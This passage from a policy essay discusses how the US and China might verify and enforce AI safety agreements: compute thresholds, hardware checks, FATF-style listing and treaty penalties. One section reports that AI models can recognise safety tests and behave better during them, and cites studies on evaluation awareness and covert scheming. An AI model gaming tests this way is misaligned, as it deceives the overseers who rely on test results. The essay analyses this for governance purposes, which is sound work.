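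The head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote in a September 2026 article that others could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to turn software flaws into weapons against China's critical infrastructure. The article also warned about political and ideological security, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). AI Safety in China's *China-US Launch AI Dialogue* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wants talks with China to aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. The two officials fear different attackers, but they could both want the same safeguard on a model that is good at hacking.

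The first version of China's framework, from 2024, warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Amodei's proposed ban on AI assistance for biological weapons addresses the same danger.

A treaty could list these three dangers and let each country test for others at home. If it required only "national safety tests", a model might pass by refusing to discuss Taiwan, without being tested for any of the three dangers.

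### What the standard could require

Proposals for a common standard keep returning to four requirements, and an inspector could check part of each one today.

| Requirement | What an inspector can establish now | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Whether the developer ran a specified test on a specified model, and the score | Whether the model is safe |
| Security of model weights | Whether the required defences exist, and whether hired attackers can get past them | Whether somebody has already copied the weights |
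| Incident reports | Whether a report arrived on time and contains the required facts | Whether the developer left incidents out |
| Limits on automated AI research | How much computing power a declared project uses | How much of the research AI is doing, and whether there are other projects |

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is well equipped to test models itself. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one, but the main American testing agency, the Commerce Department's CAISI, has a budget of only $15 million a year. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. China has no single equivalent. Many of its best specialists work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili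 umetno inteligenco* points out, although regulators have sent officials to Chinese labs to discuss limiting releases of the most advanced models.

Security matters because a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without any duty to test it. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of protection, from defences that stop amateurs to ones that might stop the most capable governments. A treaty could require developers to meet a given level and let professional penetration testers check whether they do. This requirement makes no sense for open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the standard would also need rules on which models developers may publish.

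Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would both need to make large AI companies report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and two bills that might have done so have stalled in Congress, according to Lee and Hedlin. Triolo suggests that one trigger for a notice might be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's trigger, but it probably would not have counted as the kind of harm Chan describes.

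Limits on automated AI research are the hardest to define. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes that governments specify thresholds at which such research is likely to pose severe risks. Above a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. But there is no agreed way to measure how much of a company's research its models are doing. A rule about computing power would be easier to check, but research ideas often take little computing power to develop. According to work cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), about half the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s (powerful Nvidia chips from 2022) to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find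 every cluster of that size.

A limit would still be of some use, because ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, and researchers need big clusters to find out which ones matter. Scher also guesses that a criminal ban, if governments enforced it credibly, would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. This speculative estimate assumes that governments aren't doing the research themselves.

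### Why a passed test proves less than it seems

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test. An AI model may similarly detect a safety test and behave more safely during it, even if nobody programmed it to.

Needham and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The best of these models, which are now old, was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

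*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that awareness of being tested made models less likely to act covertly against their instructions. Training had reduced this behaviour, but part of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and a test passes every safe model and catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 800 safe ones and 20 dangerous ones pass, so a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models detect the test and behave well until it ends, the test catches only 45% of the dangerous models, and 110 of them pass. A model that passes then has a 12% chance of being dangerous, but it receives the same certificate.

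Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by keeping their questions secret and making tests resemble ordinary work. They can also check records of what the model did outside tests, or examine its internal calculations for signs that it recognised one. These all help, but most require much more access than a developer gives someone who only wants a test score.

### Three approaches to verification

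*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the main recent attempt to work out what access both countries might accept. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. It first turns each goal into a claim that somebody can check, such as "this company finished test T on model M before releasing it" rather than "this company is careful". It then discusses three complementary approaches, which use oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that the available mechanisms are at different stages of development.

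#### Oversight

Oversight relies on people such as auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers, who can check things that no machine measures well, such as whether managers ignored a warning from safety staff. They need access to offices, documents, employees and models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' own reports are no substitute for outside checks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Embedded evaluators fall somewhere between the two. They can watch a model in everyday use, where it is less likely to treat the situation as a test, and they might have noticed the warning signs that OpenAI missed before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But a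 company could still deceive an evaluator who depends on it for information.

Other industries already use this approach. Scher points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

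Oversight is the most mature approach and exposes the most secrets. An evaluator with an employee's access can learn about unreleased models, training methods and customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have held back some of that access even from evaluators they chose themselves, so they are very unlikely to give it to a Chinese inspector. If each country used its own evaluators, it would protect its secrets, but each government would have to trust people who answer to the other. Embedded evaluators could therefore enforce a national law quite soon, but enforcing a treaty would also require other methods.

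#### Proof

Proof uses cryptography and specialised hardware to show that a statement is true while revealing little else. According to Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on its private data, and the other party sees only the result but can be certain that the right program and data were used.

In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the method. Both sides approved a program, and the hardware confirmed that a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, was running exactly that program. The encrypted questions and weights then went into the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

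This removes one of the main objections to foreign testing, but the pilot used a small model and involved a company that wanted it to succeed. The enclave shows only how one set of weights performed, so somebody still has to show that the company is selling the same model. The parties also have to trust the hardware. If an American company makes the chip that certifies the program, Chinese officials may suspect that American intelligence agencies can make it certify a different one.

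A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because it relies on mathematics alone. Producing one takes far more computing than the calculation it describes, which is still a serious obstacle for frontier models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats such proofs as a fallback to use if they mature. There is plenty of interest in how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on the subject in May.

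#### Infrastructure

Infrastructure-based checks cover the chips and data centres that all large AI projects need. They can show where chips are, whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers, and whether it is running only approved models.

In the design from *A system overview*, devices called network taps record the traffic inside a data centre. The operator immediately commits to each record, typically by handing over a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anybody altered the record. Inspectors later examine a random sample of the records on computers with no outside connection. Sampling keeps the work manageable. If a developer had falsified 1% of its records, an inspector who checked 300 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one.

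The taps need physical access to the whole data centre, and the traffic may include customers' questions and the model itself, so the analysis has to take place in isolation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust, which would help with Chinese suspicion of American chips. Even a perfect system would reveal how much computing power a country has and where it is, which could help an enemy plan to bomb it.

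Some of these methods are nearly ready. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think it would take about a year to introduce checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They designed these checks for American export controls but say the same checks could also help monitor international agreements. A fuller system would take longer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its scheme would put special hardware in every data centre and process the sensitive records in one shared data centre that both sides have checked.

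None of these approaches works alone. An enclave can prove that a declared model passed its tests, and an evaluator can see how the model's developer behaves, but neither can rule out an undeclared model at an undisclosed site. Only infrastructure-based checks have much chance of finding such a site, and they can't show whether the model there is safe.

### How visible is a large training run?

Inspectors can't directly measure how dangerous a model is, so many proposals use training compute as a substitute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) would prefer to have an international body approve a developer's argument that its model is safe, but they think safety science is too immature for this and use compute thresholds instead. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI by its capabilities and set no threshold, so the two countries'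 experts don't yet agree on this point.

A rough calculation shows how many chips a developer needs to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in 90 days.

- An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision most developers have used for training.
- Developers typically get about 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data, so each does 4 × 10^14 operations a second.
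- Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, in which one chip does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations.
- Dividing 10^26 by 3.1 × 10^21 gives about 32,000 chips.

Nvidia's newer B200 is somewhat more than twice as fast as the H100, so about 14,000 of them would be enough. The H100s would need roughly 32 megawatts (MW) of electricity, about as much as 25,000 American homes use, and the B200s would still need more than 20 MW.

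A data centre with 10,000 H100s, or an equivalent number of other chips, is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates that the chips use about 10 MW. The cooling towers or water chillers they need look out of place on such a small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Smaller sites are easier to hide. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container.

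Even when a data centre has been found, its use can be hard to determine, because from outside a training run may look much like running models for customers. A developer can also reach the same total compute with fewer chips by training for longer, which is why two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limit speed as well as total compute. The stricter speed limit, 10^19 operations a second, is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s at full speed, which happens to be the size at which data centres start to become hard to detect by satellite.

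### How the threshold wears away

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. Progress could be faster if AI systems take over more of the research, so the table also shows a sixfold yearly improvement. Each cell gives the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and the number of H100s that could supply it in 90 days.

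| Yearly improvement | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10^26 FLOP; 32,000 chips | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP; 10,700 chips | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP; 3,600 chips |
| 6 times | 10^26 FLOP; 32,000 chips | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP; 5,400 chips | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP; 900 chips |

Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold at which a method of enforcement stops working. Their evidence suggests that this threshold is roughly 10,000 H100s for satellite monitoring. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the developer in this example would need fewer chips than that after about 13 months. If it improves sixfold a year, this takes about eight months. Faster chips shorten the time further, because they fit the same computing power into a smaller building.

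The calculation may exaggerate the problem. Scher notes that some of the most important improvements help large models more than small ones, so smaller training runs might save less. The figure of 10,000 H100s also comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

However, the figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though concealing 100,000 would be difficult. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be more than enough for a large secret project if anyone could bring them together.

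Negotiators could lower the threshold each year to keep covering the same capability. After two years of threefold improvements, it would be close to the EU's present threshold of 10^25 FLOP. One draft treaty would start much lower, prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring it above 10^22. However, a lower threshold costs more to enforce because it covers more companies, and it doesn't make small data centres easier to find.

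A better answer is to control the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten identify three tasks: finding hidden chips, preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, and making sure that new chips go to monitored data centres. The last two get more expensive as the threshold falls, but there is no obvious threshold at which either becomes unworkable. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, only three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. The longer governments wait, the more untracked chips there will be to find and the fewer a violator will need.

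### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, a leading AI adviser to President Trump, thinks the whole effort is pointless. He told Fox News in September 2026 that, unlike in the nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union, it would be impossible to verify whether China kept a promise about AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press.

How far Sacks is right depends on what developers promise. Anyone can see that a Chinese company has put a model on sale, and an enclave could show whether the model passed a specified test. A promise not to do certain research is the hardest to verify, because eight chips may be enough to do it. A limit on large training runs falls between these in difficulty and gets harder to verify every year.

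Verification can also deter cheating without being certain to catch it. As with a developer tempted to ship early, deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If Beijing would lose four times as much by getting caught as it could gain from secret training, a chance above 25% would be enough. Three independent methods that each had a 20% chance of finding the project would together have a 49% chance. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that hides its chips from satellites will also watch its engineers for whistleblowers. Beijing would also have to actually suffer the loss if caught, which depends on the penalties.

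China has already accepted foreign inspectors in its chemical plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its civil nuclear industry, according to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail. The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their missiles without trusting each other. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that the foreseeable problems of checking AI agreements could be reduced to levels that nuclear negotiators managed successfully. That would require considerable preparation, including affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and a first, incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly. Without that preparation, Baker expects worse problems, which is closer to Sacks's view. The Soviet comparison is also weak because missile silos stayed the same size, while the computing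 power needed to train an equally capable AI model falls by two-thirds a year.

Inspectors also have to discover cheating early enough for the other country to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models this for a pause in frontier development by two countries, one of which starts six months behind the other. Gan finds that an agreement is possible only while each country gains at least as much from cooperating as it loses to the monitoring needed to deter cheating. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. But both countries keep installing chips, so after two years it would need less than six months. The leader would then have less time to notice the cheating, so more monitoring would be needed.

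In Gan's main example, cooperation remains possible for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes any agreement impossible. Gan assumed the values that produce these figures, so they aren't forecasts, and the model counts only the expense of monitoring, not the danger of giving away secrets. It still suggests that a government deciding whether to sign would do better to ask how long its inspectors could expect to find a secret project in time, and what would extend that period, than to ask whether compliance can be verified. In the model, cheaper monitoring and matching investments in safety research both extend it.

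## What would make a breach costly

A penalty deters a breach only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain from the breach. This applies to both companies and governments, but a penalty that would ruin a company may have little effect on a great power.

### Eleven days' revenue

The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about eleven days' revenue. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is instead €15 million, which is more than 3%. If the Commission catches half of all violators, the expected fine for a larger company is at most about five and a half days' revenue, which won't deter a company that would lose more than that by waiting to finish its tests.

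Even a modest delay can cost that much. A company that launches two months late and loses a tenth of its usual sales during the delay has lost six days' revenue. In the earlier example, a cautious developer permanently loses $1.2 billion of sales because customers sign with a faster rival. If its turnover is $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million and the expected fine is $300 million. The expected fine would match the lost sales only at a turnover of $80 billion. This comparison somewhat understates the fine's effect, because a fine comes straight out of profit, whereas a company that loses customers also saves the cost of serving them. If the developer would have kept half of the $1.2 billion as profit, the fine would start to deter it at a turnover of $40 billion.

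Fast growth weakens the fine further, because the Act counts turnover in the preceding financial year. If a company's turnover has tripled since then, eleven days of last year's revenue is less than four days of this year's, and a 50% chance of detection brings the expected fine below two days' revenue. The customers at stake are also worth more in a growing market, since a business that signs with a rival this year may spend several times as much next year. A slow investigation could partly offset this if the Commission uses the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases, because the company will have grown by then and will pay more. But executives deciding whether to launch this month may not worry much about a fine three years away.

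The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and losing access to a market is a heavier penalty than a fine. If Europe provides a fifth of a developer's revenue, a year's exclusion would cost it 73 days' revenue, nearly seven times the maximum fine. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss would be about 36 days' revenue. The penalty also grows with the company, because it loses whatever it would have sold in Europe during the year.

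Officials have to be willing to exclude companies, though. If they excluded only one in ten of the companies they caught, the expected loss would fall below four days' revenue, less than the loss from a fine they always imposed. They have reason to hesitate, because exclusion also hurts customers. MacCarthy cites an analyst's figure that Chinese open models make up more than a third of business use of AI through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. An American ban would disrupt that work and raise its cost. Customers would complain about a European ban on a leading American model for similar reasons. People who had already downloaded an open-weight model could also keep using it after a ban.

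### Public lists of countries

A fine based on turnover cannot punish a ministry that orders an early launch, because a ministry has no turnover. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes, cannot fine anyone but puts pressure on governments through reviews and public lists.

1. Officials from other countries review a country's laws and how well they work. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, a country counts as compliant only if it can prove this to the other members. Each cycle of reviews lasts six years, and a country that leaves key deficiencies unresolved for three years risks public listing, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle*.
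2. Poor results lead to closer scrutiny. The triggers in FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* include poor ratings on at least 20 technical standards, or low effectiveness on at least six of 11 outcomes. The country then has a one-year observation period.
3. If necessary, a joint group of experts consults the country and drafts an action plan. The group meets the countries under review three times a year, according to a summary by Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025).
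4. FATF can put the country on its "grey list". This means that the country has promised to fix its problems by agreed dates and is under increased monitoring.
5. Countries with more serious problems go on the "black list". FATF asks its members to examine dealings with them more closely and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. In October 2026 the list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, with countermeasures only against the first two, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).
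6. A grey-listed country can leave the list after it completes its action plan and inspectors confirm the reforms on site.

Côte d'Ivoire went through the later steps fairly quickly. FATF put it on the grey list in October 2024, after finding weaknesses in how the country detected and prevented illicit payments. Côte d'Ivoire then strengthened its supervision of banks, improved access to information about who owns companies, and prosecuted more cases. In June 2026 FATF decided that the country had substantially completed its plan, and after an on-site visit removed it from the list on 30 October. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) explains that listing can lead foreign banks to scrutinise a country's payments more closely, which makes those payments slower and more expensive.

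FATF does not order banks to do this. American banks' duties come from American law, and as National Law Review points out, grey-listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer connected to the country. But a bank that ignored the list might have trouble justifying that to its supervisor. As a result, many banks each impose a small penalty without any government having to decide to start a trade war.

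#### Wagman's proposal for AI

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who chaired FATF's risk group, proposes applying FATF's model to AI. Governments would first agree on norms for the risks that already worry everyone, then turn them into criteria that measure results, since technical procedures would be obsolete within months. Panels of independent experts from government and industry would assess both companies and states. Those that complied would get market access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs.

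Wagman thinks finance is a better precedent than nuclear arms control. States built nuclear weapons at identifiable sites, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world, much as banks compete across borders. FATF also changed behaviour without waiting decades for countries to ratify a treaty. In *Weaponized AI*, an earlier, undated version of the idea, Wagman called on Western countries to take the lead. The 2026 version says an understanding between the United States and China is essential, and that a broader coalition such as the G20 would have to turn it into lasting pressure.

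A second essay, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), suggests what the reviewers might look for. It proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more of the research on AI, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. A developer whose safeguards fell behind would have to slow or pause specified work. Wagman doesn't expect perfect verification, but does expect cheating to be detectable and costly enough to make compliance the rational choice, which is the deterrence condition.

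Putting the burden of proof on the country under review would help AI inspectors. They could fail a government for keeping them out of a data centre, without having to show what was inside. It would not help with data centres they didn't know about, because no country can prove that it has no secret ones.

An AI list would also need companies to do what the banks do. Cloud companies, insurers and large customers could demand more evidence from developers in a listed country, but they would probably do so only if their own regulators expected it. Members would have to pass laws to create that expectation. Even then, an anonymous user who downloads an open-weight model doesn't deal with any company that could apply the checks.

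FATF is also slow compared with AI development. Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on the list, and at the recent rate of progress, the computing power needed to train a given model falls ninefold in that time. A similar body for AI would need to start reviews as soon as an incident occurred and set deadlines of weeks or months.

FATF also has not shown that it can penalise a great power. It has never put the United States or China on either list, although its 2016 review found serious gaps in American rules for identifying who owns companies. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but has not blacklisted the country, despite Ukraine's requests. The next test is a new review of the United States, which members adopted in October 2026 and which is due for publication in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

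### Trade limits on countries outside the agreement

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to make it expensive for countries to stay out. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later had to stop exporting to them. Members also agreed to restrict imports from those countries of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that had not joined could keep trading if it showed that it was following the protocol's rules.

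A trade penalty on countries outside the agreement grows as more countries join. Suppose a country gains 4 by ignoring the rules and would lose 10 if the whole world stopped trading with it. It does better to join once members account for more than 40% of its trade. After it joins, its trading partners that are still outside lose more by staying out.

Nearly every country eventually joined the protocol, and Finke notes that none has withdrawn. Trade restrictions were probably only part of the reason. Rich members also paid for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals, and manufacturers found substitutes they could sell. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions mattered because they encouraged countries to join and stopped production from moving to countries that didn't.

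Border controls would be harder to enforce on AI than on refrigerators. The protocol's members also considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. They decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. An AI treaty would face that problem with almost all goods, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part.

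#### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes a new international organisation that would certify countries' regulation of AI rather than individual companies or models. Members would ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI was part of the supply chain. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to get its own certificate, which would stop members from quietly trading with outsiders.

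*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping already monitor whether countries adopt good rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them. In aviation, falling short can also bring a penalty. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign regulators meet the international standards. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's did not, so Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until September 2023.

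That penalty affected careful Mexican airlines as well as careless ones. Certifying countries would similarly punish a cautious AI developer because its government failed to control a rival. This could be useful, since every developer in the country would have reason to want a competent regulator. But it also raises the stakes of each decision. The organisation's other members could easily refuse to certify a small country with no frontier developers, while refusing the United States or China would disrupt a large part of world trade, and they would know this before they voted.

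*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assesses, among other things, whether a country's accreditation body has signed an international arrangement for recognising certificates, and whether its market-access rules cover AI services from abroad. These arrangements provide some groundwork by helping countries accept one another's tests, but they don't settle what happens when a country cheats.

### A treaty backed by force

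*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would go much further. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted this treaty to prevent the creation of AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until it can be made safely. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, monitor smaller runs down to 10^22, and restrict research that makes AI more capable. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs it.

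A country that suspected another of cheating would notify it and the council. The accused country would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council ordered an inspection, the country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a breach, it could require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A country could take these actions only as a last resort, and would have to keep them proportionate, explain them publicly and stop once the threat ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

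An inspection needs the consent of every council member, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. The draft still lets a country with credible evidence take protective action first and have the council review it afterwards. But between nuclear powers, that means threatening an attack that could start a war. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so these cases are very weak evidence of whether Washington would bomb a Chinese data centre.

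The penalty is enormous, but the chance that anyone would impose it on a great power is small. The threat might still deter a breach if both governments believed that a secret project could kill everyone, since they would then have a strong reason to act. The draft argues that this belief would create the political will that it concedes does not exist today. A government that only wanted its rival to finish eight weeks of tests would have no comparable reason to risk a war.

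### The right to leave

Penalties apply only while a country is a member, unless the treaty also deals with countries that leave. Finke surveyed the exit terms of comparable treaties, and the table gives several of them. (Finke lists six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

| Treaty | Notice | What members did |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody has left, but Russia has admitted a violation |
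| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed it, and withdrew again in 2003 |
| New START, on nuclear arms | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation; the treaty has expired |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
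| Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody has left |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |

Several of the arms treaties let a country leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the country decides for itself whether they have. The United States withdrew from the missile treaty because it wanted defences against terrorists and hostile states, and it faced no formal penalty. North Korea faced sanctions after its nuclear test in 2006 but kept its weapons. A government can also cheat without leaving, as Russia did with the biological weapons treaty, particularly if nobody inspects.

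Finke suggests that an AI treaty require four months' notice of withdrawal, so that members can stay ahead of an outsider. About 70% of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites require longer notice. Finke's reasoning depends on the outsider getting chips in a way members can't predict or prevent. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice for the opposite purpose, to keep a departing member from racing ahead. During that time, the member would have to move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to council-approved places abroad or permanently disable them. It would remain subject to protective actions after it left. With four months' notice and no such duty, a country could complete a 90-day training run about seven months after announcing its withdrawal. But a government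 that had decided to race would be very unlikely to give up its chips to comply with a treaty it was leaving.

The draft mentions three ways to make penalties less dependent on goodwill. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's large clusters, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's. New chips could require regular approval from several countries, which could withhold it from a member that left the treaty. Or members could move key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left. Kill switches or regular approvals would make a penalty fast and almost certain. But the switches would be dangerous in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, because each side might want to disable the other's AI first. A hacker who gained control of the switches could disable both countries' AI.

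### Who would penalise the United States or China?

Smaller economies have occasionally made a great power back down. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002. The WTO ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2 billion of American goods, many from states that mattered in the next election. Bush lifted the tariffs that December. However, the United States had less at stake than it would in frontier AI. When it lost the later steel cases, it kept those tariffs in place.

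The other great power has more leverage, and can use it without waiting for a court. The most obvious response, to stop following the rule the other side has broken, is a poor penalty for skipping a safety test because it produces a second untested model and may endanger the country that imposes it. Either government could instead withhold, for example, a tariff reduction or access to shared test results. In October 2025 China announced much tighter controls on exports of rare earths, and the United States threatened tariffs of 100%. Within weeks both had suspended measures against the other. China can evidently hurt the United States enough to get a response, but the dispute escalated very quickly.

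Denying a country chips would hit its AI development more directly. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, for the next few years, no country will be able to build a secret factory for frontier chips. The few companies that make the chips and the equipment for them are mostly in the United States or allied countries, so denial would work much better against China than against the United States. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off American companies, but all four rely on American military support in some form. Denial also takes effect slowly, because the chips a country already has keep working.

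A threat to withhold chips deters China only if China would otherwise get them, and the United States already restricts the best ones. A treaty might therefore have to provide chips before the prospect of losing them could deter a breach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a proposal by Belfield for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers a similar incentive by letting members keep using their AI chips under supervision.

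Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government known for breaking its promises may find it harder to reach other agreements, and it loses more this way if it still gains a lot from trading with countries that lack advanced AI. But a country that expected AI to make it too powerful to need those partners would have little reason to protect its reputation with them, and it would also have the most to gain from cheating.

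The penalty for a breach is in effect limited to what a country would lose by leaving the treaty, because a country facing a heavier penalty can leave instead. Suppose a government would gain 10 from a secret training run, has a 50% chance of getting caught, and would lose 12 by leaving. If it had to accept a penalty of 24 when caught, its expected loss would be 12, enough to deter it. Since it can leave instead, its expected loss is only 6, so it cheats.

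Trade limits on non-parties and duties on departing members make a breach more damaging to the country that commits it. They also make governments warier of joining, and Finke expects countries that feel trapped to be more likely to break the agreement. Making membership valuable is safer. China could receive advanced chips for data centres that inspectors monitor, and the United States could receive a dependable supply of rare earths and the right to see inside those data centres. The first penalty for a late or incomplete test could then be a month without new chips or rare earths. Either government could impose this without much risk of war, and the other could accept it without leaving the agreement.

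## Why Washington and Beijing have not accepted binding rules

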